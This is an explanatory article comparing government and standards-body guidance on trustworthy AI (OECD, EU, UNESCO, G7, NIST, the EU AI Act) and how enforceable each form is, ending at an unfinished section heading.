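# Government and standards-body guidance on trustworthy AI, and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

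## What is guidance on trustworthy AI, and what force does it have?

Guidance on trustworthy AI consists of principles, risk frameworks and technical standards. It sets out which properties an AI system should have before people rely on it, and how the organisations behind the system should behave. Governments, intergovernmental organisations and standards bodies have been issuing it since 2019, and most of it is voluntary. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where participants used the same terms and focused on the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, a law published in 2024, makes part of the guidance compulsory for some systems.

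### Who issues it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum in which 38 mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has more than 190 member states. The G7 is an informal group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders issue joint statements but cannot legislate together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards but does not regulate companies.

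The other issuers are standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and they have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also write standards at the Commission's request. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards.

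All of these standards bodies work by consensus, so it matters who takes part. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, warned that a few companies with the largest datasets hold most AI capability, and that this imbalance could skew the consensus. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association that favours industry-led standards, complains in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that some participants, governments as well as companies, use the drafting process to advance their own trade or policy interests.

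### Trustworthy, responsible and safe

Roughly, "trustworthy" describes a system, "responsible" describes the conduct of the people who build or use it, and "safe" is one of several properties that make a system trustworthy, though official usage is looser.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It gives fifteen characteristics as examples, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency, and which of them apply depends on the product and the setting. Because the definition requires verifiability, a system that behaves perfectly does not qualify if its maker has no evidence to show for it. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the High-Level Expert Group on AI that advised the European Commission, requires a trustworthy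 system to be lawful and ethical as well as robust.

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) describes "responsible AI" as emphasising accountability and governance, but adds that people sometimes use the term interchangeably with "trustworthy AI", "ethical AI" and "human-centred AI". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) joins the two ideas in the phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". They are hardest to separate when it comes to accountability. ISO and IEC take a system's accountability to mean that one can trace an action to whoever or whatever performed it, and an organisation's to mean an obligation to answer for what it has done. Accountability therefore appears in lists of what a system should be and in lists of what a company should do.

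"Safe" has a narrow, engineering sense and a broad one. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the narrow sense, taken from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, in which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Whether a system counts as safe therefore depends heavily on who defines those conditions. By this definition, a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants may be safe but still untrustworthy, because it is unfair.

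At the Bletchley Park summit, "AI safety" mainly meant preventing the serious harm that frontier AI might cause through deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. The summit used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now well behind it.

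### Deserving trust and being trusted

Trustworthiness is also different from trust, though much of the official language conflates the two. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude that users may adopt towards it. People may therefore rely on systems that are not trustworthy or ignore systems that are.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in an AI system as "warranted" if changing the system's trustworthiness would change how much people trust it. Suppose an engineer made a diagnostic model markedly worse. Doctors' trust in the model would be warranted if it fell in response, but not if it stayed the same because a polished interface had won them over. A good interface may accompany a good model, since a well-funded project can afford both, but it does not make the model reliable.

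Governments want AI to be both trustworthy and trusted. The OECD's members describe trust as "a key enabler of digital transformation", and NIST expects better risk management to raise trustworthiness and "in turn, cultivate public trust". That second step is an assumption. *Who to Trust, How and Why* found a lack of clear evidence on whether, and in what circumstances, adherence to ethical principles leads people to trust a system. A rise or fall in public trust would therefore not show whether the guidance had made AI better.

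### The order of force

Most guidance on AI is soft law, meaning commitments and guidance that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Soft law can still have some effect. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that is not legally binding, but that adhering governments are expected to do their best to meet. The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which bind its members, but it chose a Recommendation for AI. Soft-law commitments also vary in strength. In 2019 the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and Russia, adopted the principles in the OECD's text but, as Lewis and colleagues point out, only "noted" the part about international co-operation.

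The force of a guidance document depends on who can check compliance and what they can do about a breach, not on how strongly it is worded. Lewis and colleagues sorted the sentences of several AI ethics documents by the conventions of standards drafting, which separate requirements from recommendations and permissions. They found "must" and "required" in the EU expert group's guidelines, even though those guidelines are not binding.

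| Kind of document | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, usually through an intergovernmental organisation | Nobody checks individual systems; the organisation reviews overall progress every few years | Criticism, at most |
| Risk framework | A public agency, after consultation | The organisation that uses it | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it |
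| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body, by consensus | The user, or an auditor whom the user hires | The user can no longer honestly claim to conform |
| Certification | A certification body, which issues a certificate against a standard | The body's auditors | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| Contract or procurement condition | The buyer, often in negotiation with the seller | The buyer | Withheld payment, termination or damages |
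| Statute with penalties | A legislature | A regulator, and in the end the courts | Fines, or an order to correct or withdraw the product |

Standards, certificates and statutes all depend on conformity assessment, which means checking that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Either an outside body or the maker itself can do the checking, so a system that "has passed its conformity assessment" may not have been independently checked.

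One requirement, that a human can override the system, shows how the force changes from one kind of document to the next.

Since its revision in 2024, the OECD's Recommendation on AI has called for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This principle is very general. The OECD counts 47 adherents, none of which has agreed to a test of how fast an override must work or who should hold the controls. The OECD has no procedure against a company in an adhering country that sells a system with no off switch, or against that country's government. A committee reports on how the Recommendation is working, within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that.

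Organisations that follow NIST's risk framework put mechanisms in place to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and make sure that particular people know this is their job. Assigning this responsibility is a useful addition, because an override offers little protection if nobody feels entitled to use it. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so each organisation largely decides for itself when a problem is serious enough to act on.

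A technical standard can make the requirement testable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines controllability as a property that allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in a system's functioning, so even a system that only another machine can stop counts as controllable. The vocabulary itself imposes no requirements. A standard that does might require the system to halt within two seconds of an operator's command, and a tester could then record a pass or a fail.

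The value of a certificate depends on what the underlying standard covers. Certification against a product standard involves testing the product. If the standard instead covers how an organisation manages its AI, the auditor looks for a written procedure, a named person responsible for it and records that staff have followed it, and may never examine the AI system itself.

A buyer can make guidance binding through a contract, without new legislation. A city buying software to screen benefit claims could include a working override in the acceptance tests and refuse to pay until the software passes. The ICC classes procurement requirements as soft law, along with standards and codes of conduct. That seems right for a purchasing policy, but a court can enforce a signed contract between the parties. The contract usually protects only those parties, which would leave out a claimant whom the software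 wrongly rejects.

Statute has the most force. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit, to design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and can stop it. Under the Act as published in 2024, a company that breaks this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation left the human oversight obligation unchanged but delayed it by 16 months for the Act's listed high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year in which the whole law takes effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks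 the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and considers the amendment mostly cosmetic, a change that has merely given Brussels more time. Critics on the other side can fairly object that nobody yet has to follow the only version of the override rule backed by a fine.

Guidance with more force tends to apply more narrowly. The OECD's sentence about overrides covers every AI system in 47 jurisdictions, while the Act's covers certain uses in one market. A document's force can also change when a contract or law refers to it. A contract can require a supplier to follow a voluntary framework, and a law can give a standard legal effect. For example, EU law presumes that whoever meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirement it covers. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

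### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- **8 April 2019:** The High-Level Expert Group on AI presents its ethics guidelines to the European Commission.
- **22 May 2019:** The OECD's member governments adopt the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders welcome principles drawn from it in June.
- **May 2020:** ISO and IEC publish a technical report surveying the field, ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020).
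- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST publishes its risk management framework.
- **30 October 2023:** The G7 issues a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of its Hiroshima Process.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.
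- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.
- **July 2024:** The AI Act appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- **June to August 2026:** The European Parliament adopts the amendments that postpone the high-risk duties. The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system takes effect on schedule, on 2 August.
- **September 2026:** US federal agencies receive an order to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI.

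## What do the main sets of principles for trustworthy AI ask for?

The OECD's Recommendation (2019) and UNESCO's (2021) are agreements between governments. An appointed group of experts wrote the EU's ethics guidelines (2019), and G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima Process documents (2023), which address the developers of the most advanced systems. All these texts call for AI that is safe, fair, transparent and accountable, but they attach different duties to those words.

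### The OECD Recommendation

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities prepared the ground for the OECD text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. It contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement. In their current form they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: use AI to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
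- Human rights and democratic values, among them fairness and privacy: respect these and the rule of law throughout a system's life, address misinformation that AI amplifies, and provide safeguards such as human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability: tell people when they are dealing with AI, describe what the system can and cannot do, explain its outputs "where feasible and useful", and give anyone whom an output harms the information needed to challenge it.
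- Robustness, security and safety: make sure that the system works appropriately in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable risks, and that people can override it.
- Accountability: answer for the system's proper functioning, keep datasets and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase.

Five further recommendations are for governments only, which should invest in research, widen access to data and computing power, let developers test systems in controlled environments, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally, including on technical standards.

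Most of the duties on AI actors include a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context" or "consistent with the state of the art". These qualifiers let the same text apply to both a start-up and a tax authority, but they make it hard to show that anyone has failed to meet a duty.

### What the revisions changed

On 8 November 2023 the OECD's governing Council revised only the definition of an AI system in its Recommendation. The new definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "content" brings in generative AI. The definition also allows for unstated objectives and for systems that keep changing after deployment. In its report on how governments have carried out the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) notes that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI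 adopted this definition. It may be the most consequential sentence in the Recommendation because it helps determine what the law covers in those two texts.

Ministers revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024.

| Provision | 2019 text | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Mentioned natural environments and sustainable development | Adds environmental sustainability by name |
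| Rights and fairness | Headed "Human-centred values and fairness"; safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy in the heading; asks for "human agency and oversight"; adds misinformation, misuse and use outside the intended purpose |
| Transparency | People could challenge an outcome on the basis of plain information about the factors and logic behind it | Adds capabilities, limitations and data sources; requires the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful" |
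| Robustness, security and safety | Included traceability and risk management | Moves both to accountability; adds override, repair and safe decommissioning, and measures to protect the integrity of information |
| Accountability | One sentence on answering for a system | Adds traceability, risk management and co-operation with suppliers and users; narrows "bias" to "harmful bias"; adds labour and intellectual property rights |
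| Recommendations to governments | Digital ecosystem, enabling policy, metrics | Adds open science, open-source tools, rules that work across borders and social protection for displaced workers; replaces "metrics" with "indicators" |
| Definitions | Life cycle described at two levels | Describes it at one level; counts knowing how to manage risks as AI knowledge |

The override clause is new in substance. The report that proposed it refers to the discussion at Bletchley Park about humans losing control of AI systems.

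The OECD presents the transparency change as a clarification, but it gives companies more to disclose, including where their data came from, and may also let them explain less about individual decisions. Under the 2019 text, people were to be able to challenge a decision based on plain information about its factors and logic. A company may now argue that such an explanation is not feasible. It must still supply information that makes a challenge possible, but the text does not specify what that information is.

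### The EU expert group's seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members, whom the European Commission chose from universities, companies and civil society. No parliament or council of ministers adopted its guidelines. The group began with four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them:

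- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system, and someone can intervene in its operation or decide not to use it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate and reproducible results.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, checks its quality and controls who has access.
- Transparency: the organisation documents data and decisions, can explain them, and does not pass the system off as human.
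- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developers avoid unfair bias, design for people with disabilities and consult those affected.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers energy use and the effects on work, social relations and democracy.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, the organisation reports harmful effects, and people can obtain redress.

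The guidelines address everyone who designs, deploys, uses or is affected by AI. The group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, but it left legal compliance to other documents and dealt only with ethics and robustness.

In July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 organisations and individuals, the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. It turns the seven requirements into questions for a project team, such as whether the team has provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. The list makes the guidelines much easier to use, and a team that answers honestly may well find gaps it had missed. But the team assesses itself, and nobody collects the answers. Several of the requirements later became legal duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

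### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation in November 2021. The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, was not a member at the time. The Recommendation is addressed first to governments, and through them to companies and other AI actors.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just societies. It also sets out ten principles, seven of which are familiar: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. UNESCO's members added public awareness and literacy, governance that involves many stakeholders, and proportionality.

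Proportionality is the most demanding of the ten principles. An organisation should justify using AI at all and choose a method that does not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. Under the same principle, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Elsewhere the Recommendation rules out handing life-and-death decisions to AI systems and granting them legal personality, and commitments this definite are unusual in a text of this kind.

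Eleven policy chapters turn the values into tasks for ministries, in areas including data, the environment, gender, culture, education, labour and health. The contrast with the G7 is sharpest on gender. *The Gender Code*, a 2025 study of how international AI guidance treats gender, found that neither of the main Hiroshima documents explicitly mentions it, and that the G7's code does not explicitly call for diversity in development teams.

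UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to report on what they have done about UNESCO's recommendations. UNESCO also offers governments two kinds of assessment. In the readiness assessment, a government examines its country's laws, institutions and skills, but does not have to examine any AI systems. The impact assessment is for particular systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, records that many countries carried out the readiness assessment in 2024.

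The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) describes a dataset that uses UNESCO's Recommendation to compare how companies govern AI. The dataset is meant to help investors see which companies are ahead and which are behind, and anticipate legal liability. This gives companies a commercial reason to take notice of a text addressed mainly to states.

### The Hiroshima Process

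The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October its leaders welcomed two documents, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the longer G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Both address organisations that develop the most advanced systems, whether companies, universities or public bodies, and both list the same eleven actions:

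1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish a report on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses for every significant new release.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
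5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), servers and data against intruders and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
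10. Contribute to international technical standards and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is more specific than the principles about what to test for. Developers should consider whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, find or exploit software vulnerabilities, or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider whether it could copy itself or train other models.

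However, the code is weaker than the principles on training data. Under the principles, organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the code lists transparency only as one of the measures they "could" take.

Neither document included a way to check compliance. At the G7's request, the OECD built a public reporting scheme and launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports and a survey of 110 people. It notes that the original questionnaire had 39 open-ended questions and no page limit. Only organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD Recommendation, may take part, which excludes Chinese developers.

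The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to report at least once a year and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if the organisation's conduct contradicts its report, but it depends on journalists, employees or others outside the OECD to expose the contradiction.

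The first reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both those practices and particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find a corporate policy in one report and test results in the other.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-box answers with free text, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD lists 35 reports published in 2026 by 19 November, up from 25 in all of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published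 reports in both years. Mistral AI and SoftBank made the pledge but had not yet published a report under the new version.

In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) examined 31 reports in the new format and found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks. Only eight described assessments that also cover the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. Some organisations may do more than they reported, but this is a serious gap because an agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do.

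### How much agreement is there?

Researchers have measured agreement between AI guidelines by counting the themes that recur in them. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 prominent documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in every one, but human control of technology in only 69 per cent. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles.

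These counts show that the documents share a vocabulary, but the documents are not independent of one another. The G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and the G7 states that its documents build on the OECD's principles. The samples are also weighted towards rich countries. More than a third of the documents that Jobin and colleagues analysed came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The same study found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant, to whom it applied and how to put it into practice.

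That is also true of the four main texts.

| | OECD | EU expert group | UNESCO | G7 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main addressees | Governments and AI actors | Everyone who builds, uses or is affected by AI | Governments, then AI actors | Developers of the most advanced systems |
| Safety | No unreasonable risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accurate results | Prevention of harm to people and the environment | Tests for weapons, cyber and self-replication risks |
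| Fairness | Non-discrimination and equality | Also accessible design and consultation | Also a fair share of AI's benefits within and between countries | Better data to reduce harmful bias |
| Privacy | Respect for privacy and data protection | Also data quality and access controls | Data protection throughout the life cycle | Safeguards against disclosure of personal data |
| Transparency | Explanation of outputs to people affected | Traceable, explainable decisions | Explanation, balanced against other principles | Public reports on major releases |
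| Human control | Oversight and override | Oversight suited to the system | No life-and-death decisions by AI | No separate action |
| Accountability | Traceability and risk management | Audit and redress | Responsibility stays with people | Published governance policies |
| Environment | A stated aim | Part of one requirement | A value, a principle and a policy chapter | Part of the research agenda |
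| Follow-up | Periodic report on all adherents | Self-assessment | Reports by states, readiness assessment | Voluntary annual reports by organisations |

The principles differ on what transparency requires. If a model rejects someone's job application, the OECD and EU texts call for an explanation that the applicant can understand. The developer of the underlying model can satisfy the G7 code's action on transparency by reporting what the model can do and how it performed in tests. Even an excellent report may not explain the rejection, and an employer could explain every decision clearly without knowing whether the same model can help a user write malware.

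The meaning of "safety" varies just as widely. For medical device makers, the OECD's wording covers failures in ordinary use and foreseeable misuse. The G7's list mostly covers harm that a very capable model could help someone do, or could do itself. A developer could pass one set of tests and fail the other, so a claim to have met "international principles on safety" means little unless the developer names the document.

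### When two principles conflict

Explaining a decision can expose personal data. Suppose a lender's model counts unpaid debts registered at an applicant's address. A woman who lives with her brother applies for a loan, and the lender rejects her mainly because of his debts. An honest explanation would reveal debts that he may have kept private. Citing her "household's credit history" would reveal them almost as surely, since only two people live there. Telling her only that her score was too low would protect him, but she could not discover that she was judged on someone else's conduct, or correct the mistake if the debts were actually a previous tenant's.

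The OECD's principles call for both privacy and explanation, and do not rank them. The OECD describes all five principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole. The lender could cite the phrase "where feasible and useful" to shorten its explanation, but it would still owe her enough information to challenge the result. The conflict does not arise under the G7 code, which does not call for explanations of individual decisions.

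The EU expert group was more definite, saying that developers should identify such a conflict, reason about it openly and document their choice. If they find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. UNESCO's text allows governments and companies to balance transparency against privacy, but someone applying its proportionality principle would first ask whether the lender needed data about other people in the household at all.

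Removing the household data would probably be the best solution. The lender could then explain its decision fully without exposing the brother, though its predictions might be less accurate. If a system needs such data, an independent reviewer could examine the whole file and overturn a mistaken decision without disclosing what the file contains. But someone would have to appoint and pay that reviewer, and none of the four texts sets up such a body.

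### What governments have done with the OECD principles

The OECD's 2024 report found that 41 of the then 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD database contained 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, about 850 of them from adherents and the European Union. The report concludes that there is evidence of progress on each of the five values-based principles.

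That evidence consists mainly of policies that governments themselves reported to the OECD, which surveys their officials twice a year. A research grant, an advisory council and a binding law each count as an initiative. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act appears several times as an example of implementation, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. By the report's own account, mechanisms to monitor and evaluate national strategies were still rare.

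Most governments had issued non-binding guidelines on human rights and fairness. The OECD had found the same in its 2023 stocktake, and noted that only some countries had developed human rights impact assessments. The Netherlands made such an assessment mandatory when public authorities use algorithms.

Adherents who answered a questionnaire for the 2024 report mostly described the principles as useful for shaping national policy and aligning it with other countries' policies. Their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures. Several wanted technical standards and certification, and several thought the principles were insufficient without regulation. The report states that most adherents regarded cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but its chart of those risks draws on only seven respondents, and its chart of opportunities draws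 on seventeen.

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced an index to track national progress. According to the OECD summary, the index concentrates on the five recommendations to governments. A country could therefore improve its position by investing in research and skills, even if the AI systems its citizens encounter became no fairer or safer.

### From principles to due diligence

The OECD's answer to the difficulty its members reported is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) released in February 2026. Due diligence here means a continuing effort by a company to find and deal with the harm connected to its business. The guidance combines the AI principles with the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, and sets out six steps:

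1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management. A company might make a senior manager responsible for AI risks, set thresholds for the risk it will tolerate and protect staff who raise concerns.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm. Developers should keep an up-to-date register of their AI systems and look for risks in incident databases, court cases and complaints. They should also consider how systems interact, since two that are harmless separately may cause harm together.
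3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm. Depending on the case, that can mean changing a system, suspending it or ending a business relationship.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one, where appropriate.

Companies are expected to work on these steps at the same time and return to them as systems change.

The guidance covers enterprises that design, develop, deploy or operate AI, suppliers of the data, code, computing power and money behind it, and ordinary businesses that use it. For example, it applies to an investor, a data-labelling firm and a bank that uses an AI hiring tool. Smaller companies should also carry out due diligence, in proportion to their size and the severity of the harm. Separate OECD guidance covers the supply chains behind AI hardware, such as mining and component manufacture.

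What a company should do depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. This is a real improvement on the 2019 principles. Under those, AI actors were to act "based on their roles", which gave a bank, for example, little help in working out what it owed to applicants rejected by software it had bought.

The OECD also says its guidance fills gaps in other frameworks on consulting the people affected and remedying harm. It asks companies to give workers and communities timely and truthful information and to hear their views before making major decisions. OECD Watch, a civil-society network that commented on the drafts, praises the guidance for covering matters that many parallel laws and standards miss. But the OECD acknowledges that a firm with hundreds of AI systems may be able to consult people about individual products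 only in certain high-risk settings.

For each step, tables list related provisions in other documents, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC standards and the Hiroshima code. A company that already follows one of these can see what it has covered and what it still has to do. The OECD warns against treating the provisions as equivalent or using the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

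The guidance is voluntary, but it connects AI to an existing complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to the guidelines for multinational enterprises must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about companies. For example, a trade union could complain that an employer had introduced software to monitor staff without consulting them or assessing the risks. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine the employer or order it to switch the software off.

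## How does the US risk management framework work?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary procedure for finding, measuring and treating the risks of an AI system. Congress asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 after three public workshops and comments on two drafts. It is for organisations of any size in any industry, whether they build AI systems or only buy them. The framework lists results that an organisation can check for itself, such as having an inventory of the AI systems it uses, whereas the OECD's principles state aims.

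The first half of the document explains risk and trustworthiness. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A rare failure in a system that controls a dam may therefore deserve more attention than a daily failure in a music app. The second half, which NIST also publishes online as the *AI RMF Core*, sets out four functions, or groups of tasks: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

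### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

| Characteristic | What it means | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions | A necessary condition for trustworthiness, and the base for the rest |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Improves when deployers have clear information and people can shut the system down |
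| Secure and resilient | It keeps out intruders, and recovers from attacks and unexpected events | Security includes resilience, which in turn overlaps with reliability |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Bears on all the others; accountability presupposes transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean | Makes faults easier to find, but may conflict with accuracy or privacy |
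| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which may then affect fairness |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users have dealt with discrimination and harmful bias | Balanced predictions are not enough if disabled people cannot use the system |

Validity comes first because the other characteristics matter little without it. A diagnostic model with perfect privacy protection and fully published documentation is still useless if its diagnoses are wrong. Accuracy alone is not enough either, and NIST considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable. Transparency does not make a system accurate, secure or fair, but without it outsiders can hardly tell whether the system has those qualities.

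NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency is about what happened, explainability is about how the system reached its decision, and interpretability is about why it did so and what that means for the user. For example, if a screening tool rejects a driver's job application, she can learn what happened from a record of the rejection, and how from a description of the scoring method. To understand why, she needs to know that her score fell because the tool found no current licence. She can then send in the licence.

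In the framework, "bias" also has a broader meaning than in everyday use. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, for instance from a company's past hiring practices. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the population. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret the output, as when a recruiter trusts a high score too readily. All three can occur without prejudice, so an employer cannot rule out bias by showing that its staff meant well.

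NIST writes that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but also that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that improving one may make another worse. These statements are compatible only if an organisation using the framework first decides which characteristics matter for its system. NIST asks the organisation to make trade-offs openly and justify them, but provides no formula for weighing, for example, two points of accuracy against a gain in privacy.

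### The four functions

NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. There are 19 categories and 72 subcategories in all.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and assign responsibility | 6 | 19 | Govern 2.3: executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment" |
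| Map | Establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | Map 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | Measure 2.11: fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented" |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | 4 | 13 | Manage 1.3: "Risk response options can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" |

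The subcategories describe outcomes and mostly leave open how to reach them. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each one. Govern applies to the whole organisation and is part of the other three functions, which can apply to a single system. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map, and then repeat Measure and Manage as the system and its surroundings change.

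Organisations may also pick only some of the categories and subcategories. A supplier that "follows the NIST framework" may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only a dozen, so customers should ask how many. NIST does not certify organisations for following the framework, but auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

### A hiring tool taken through the framework

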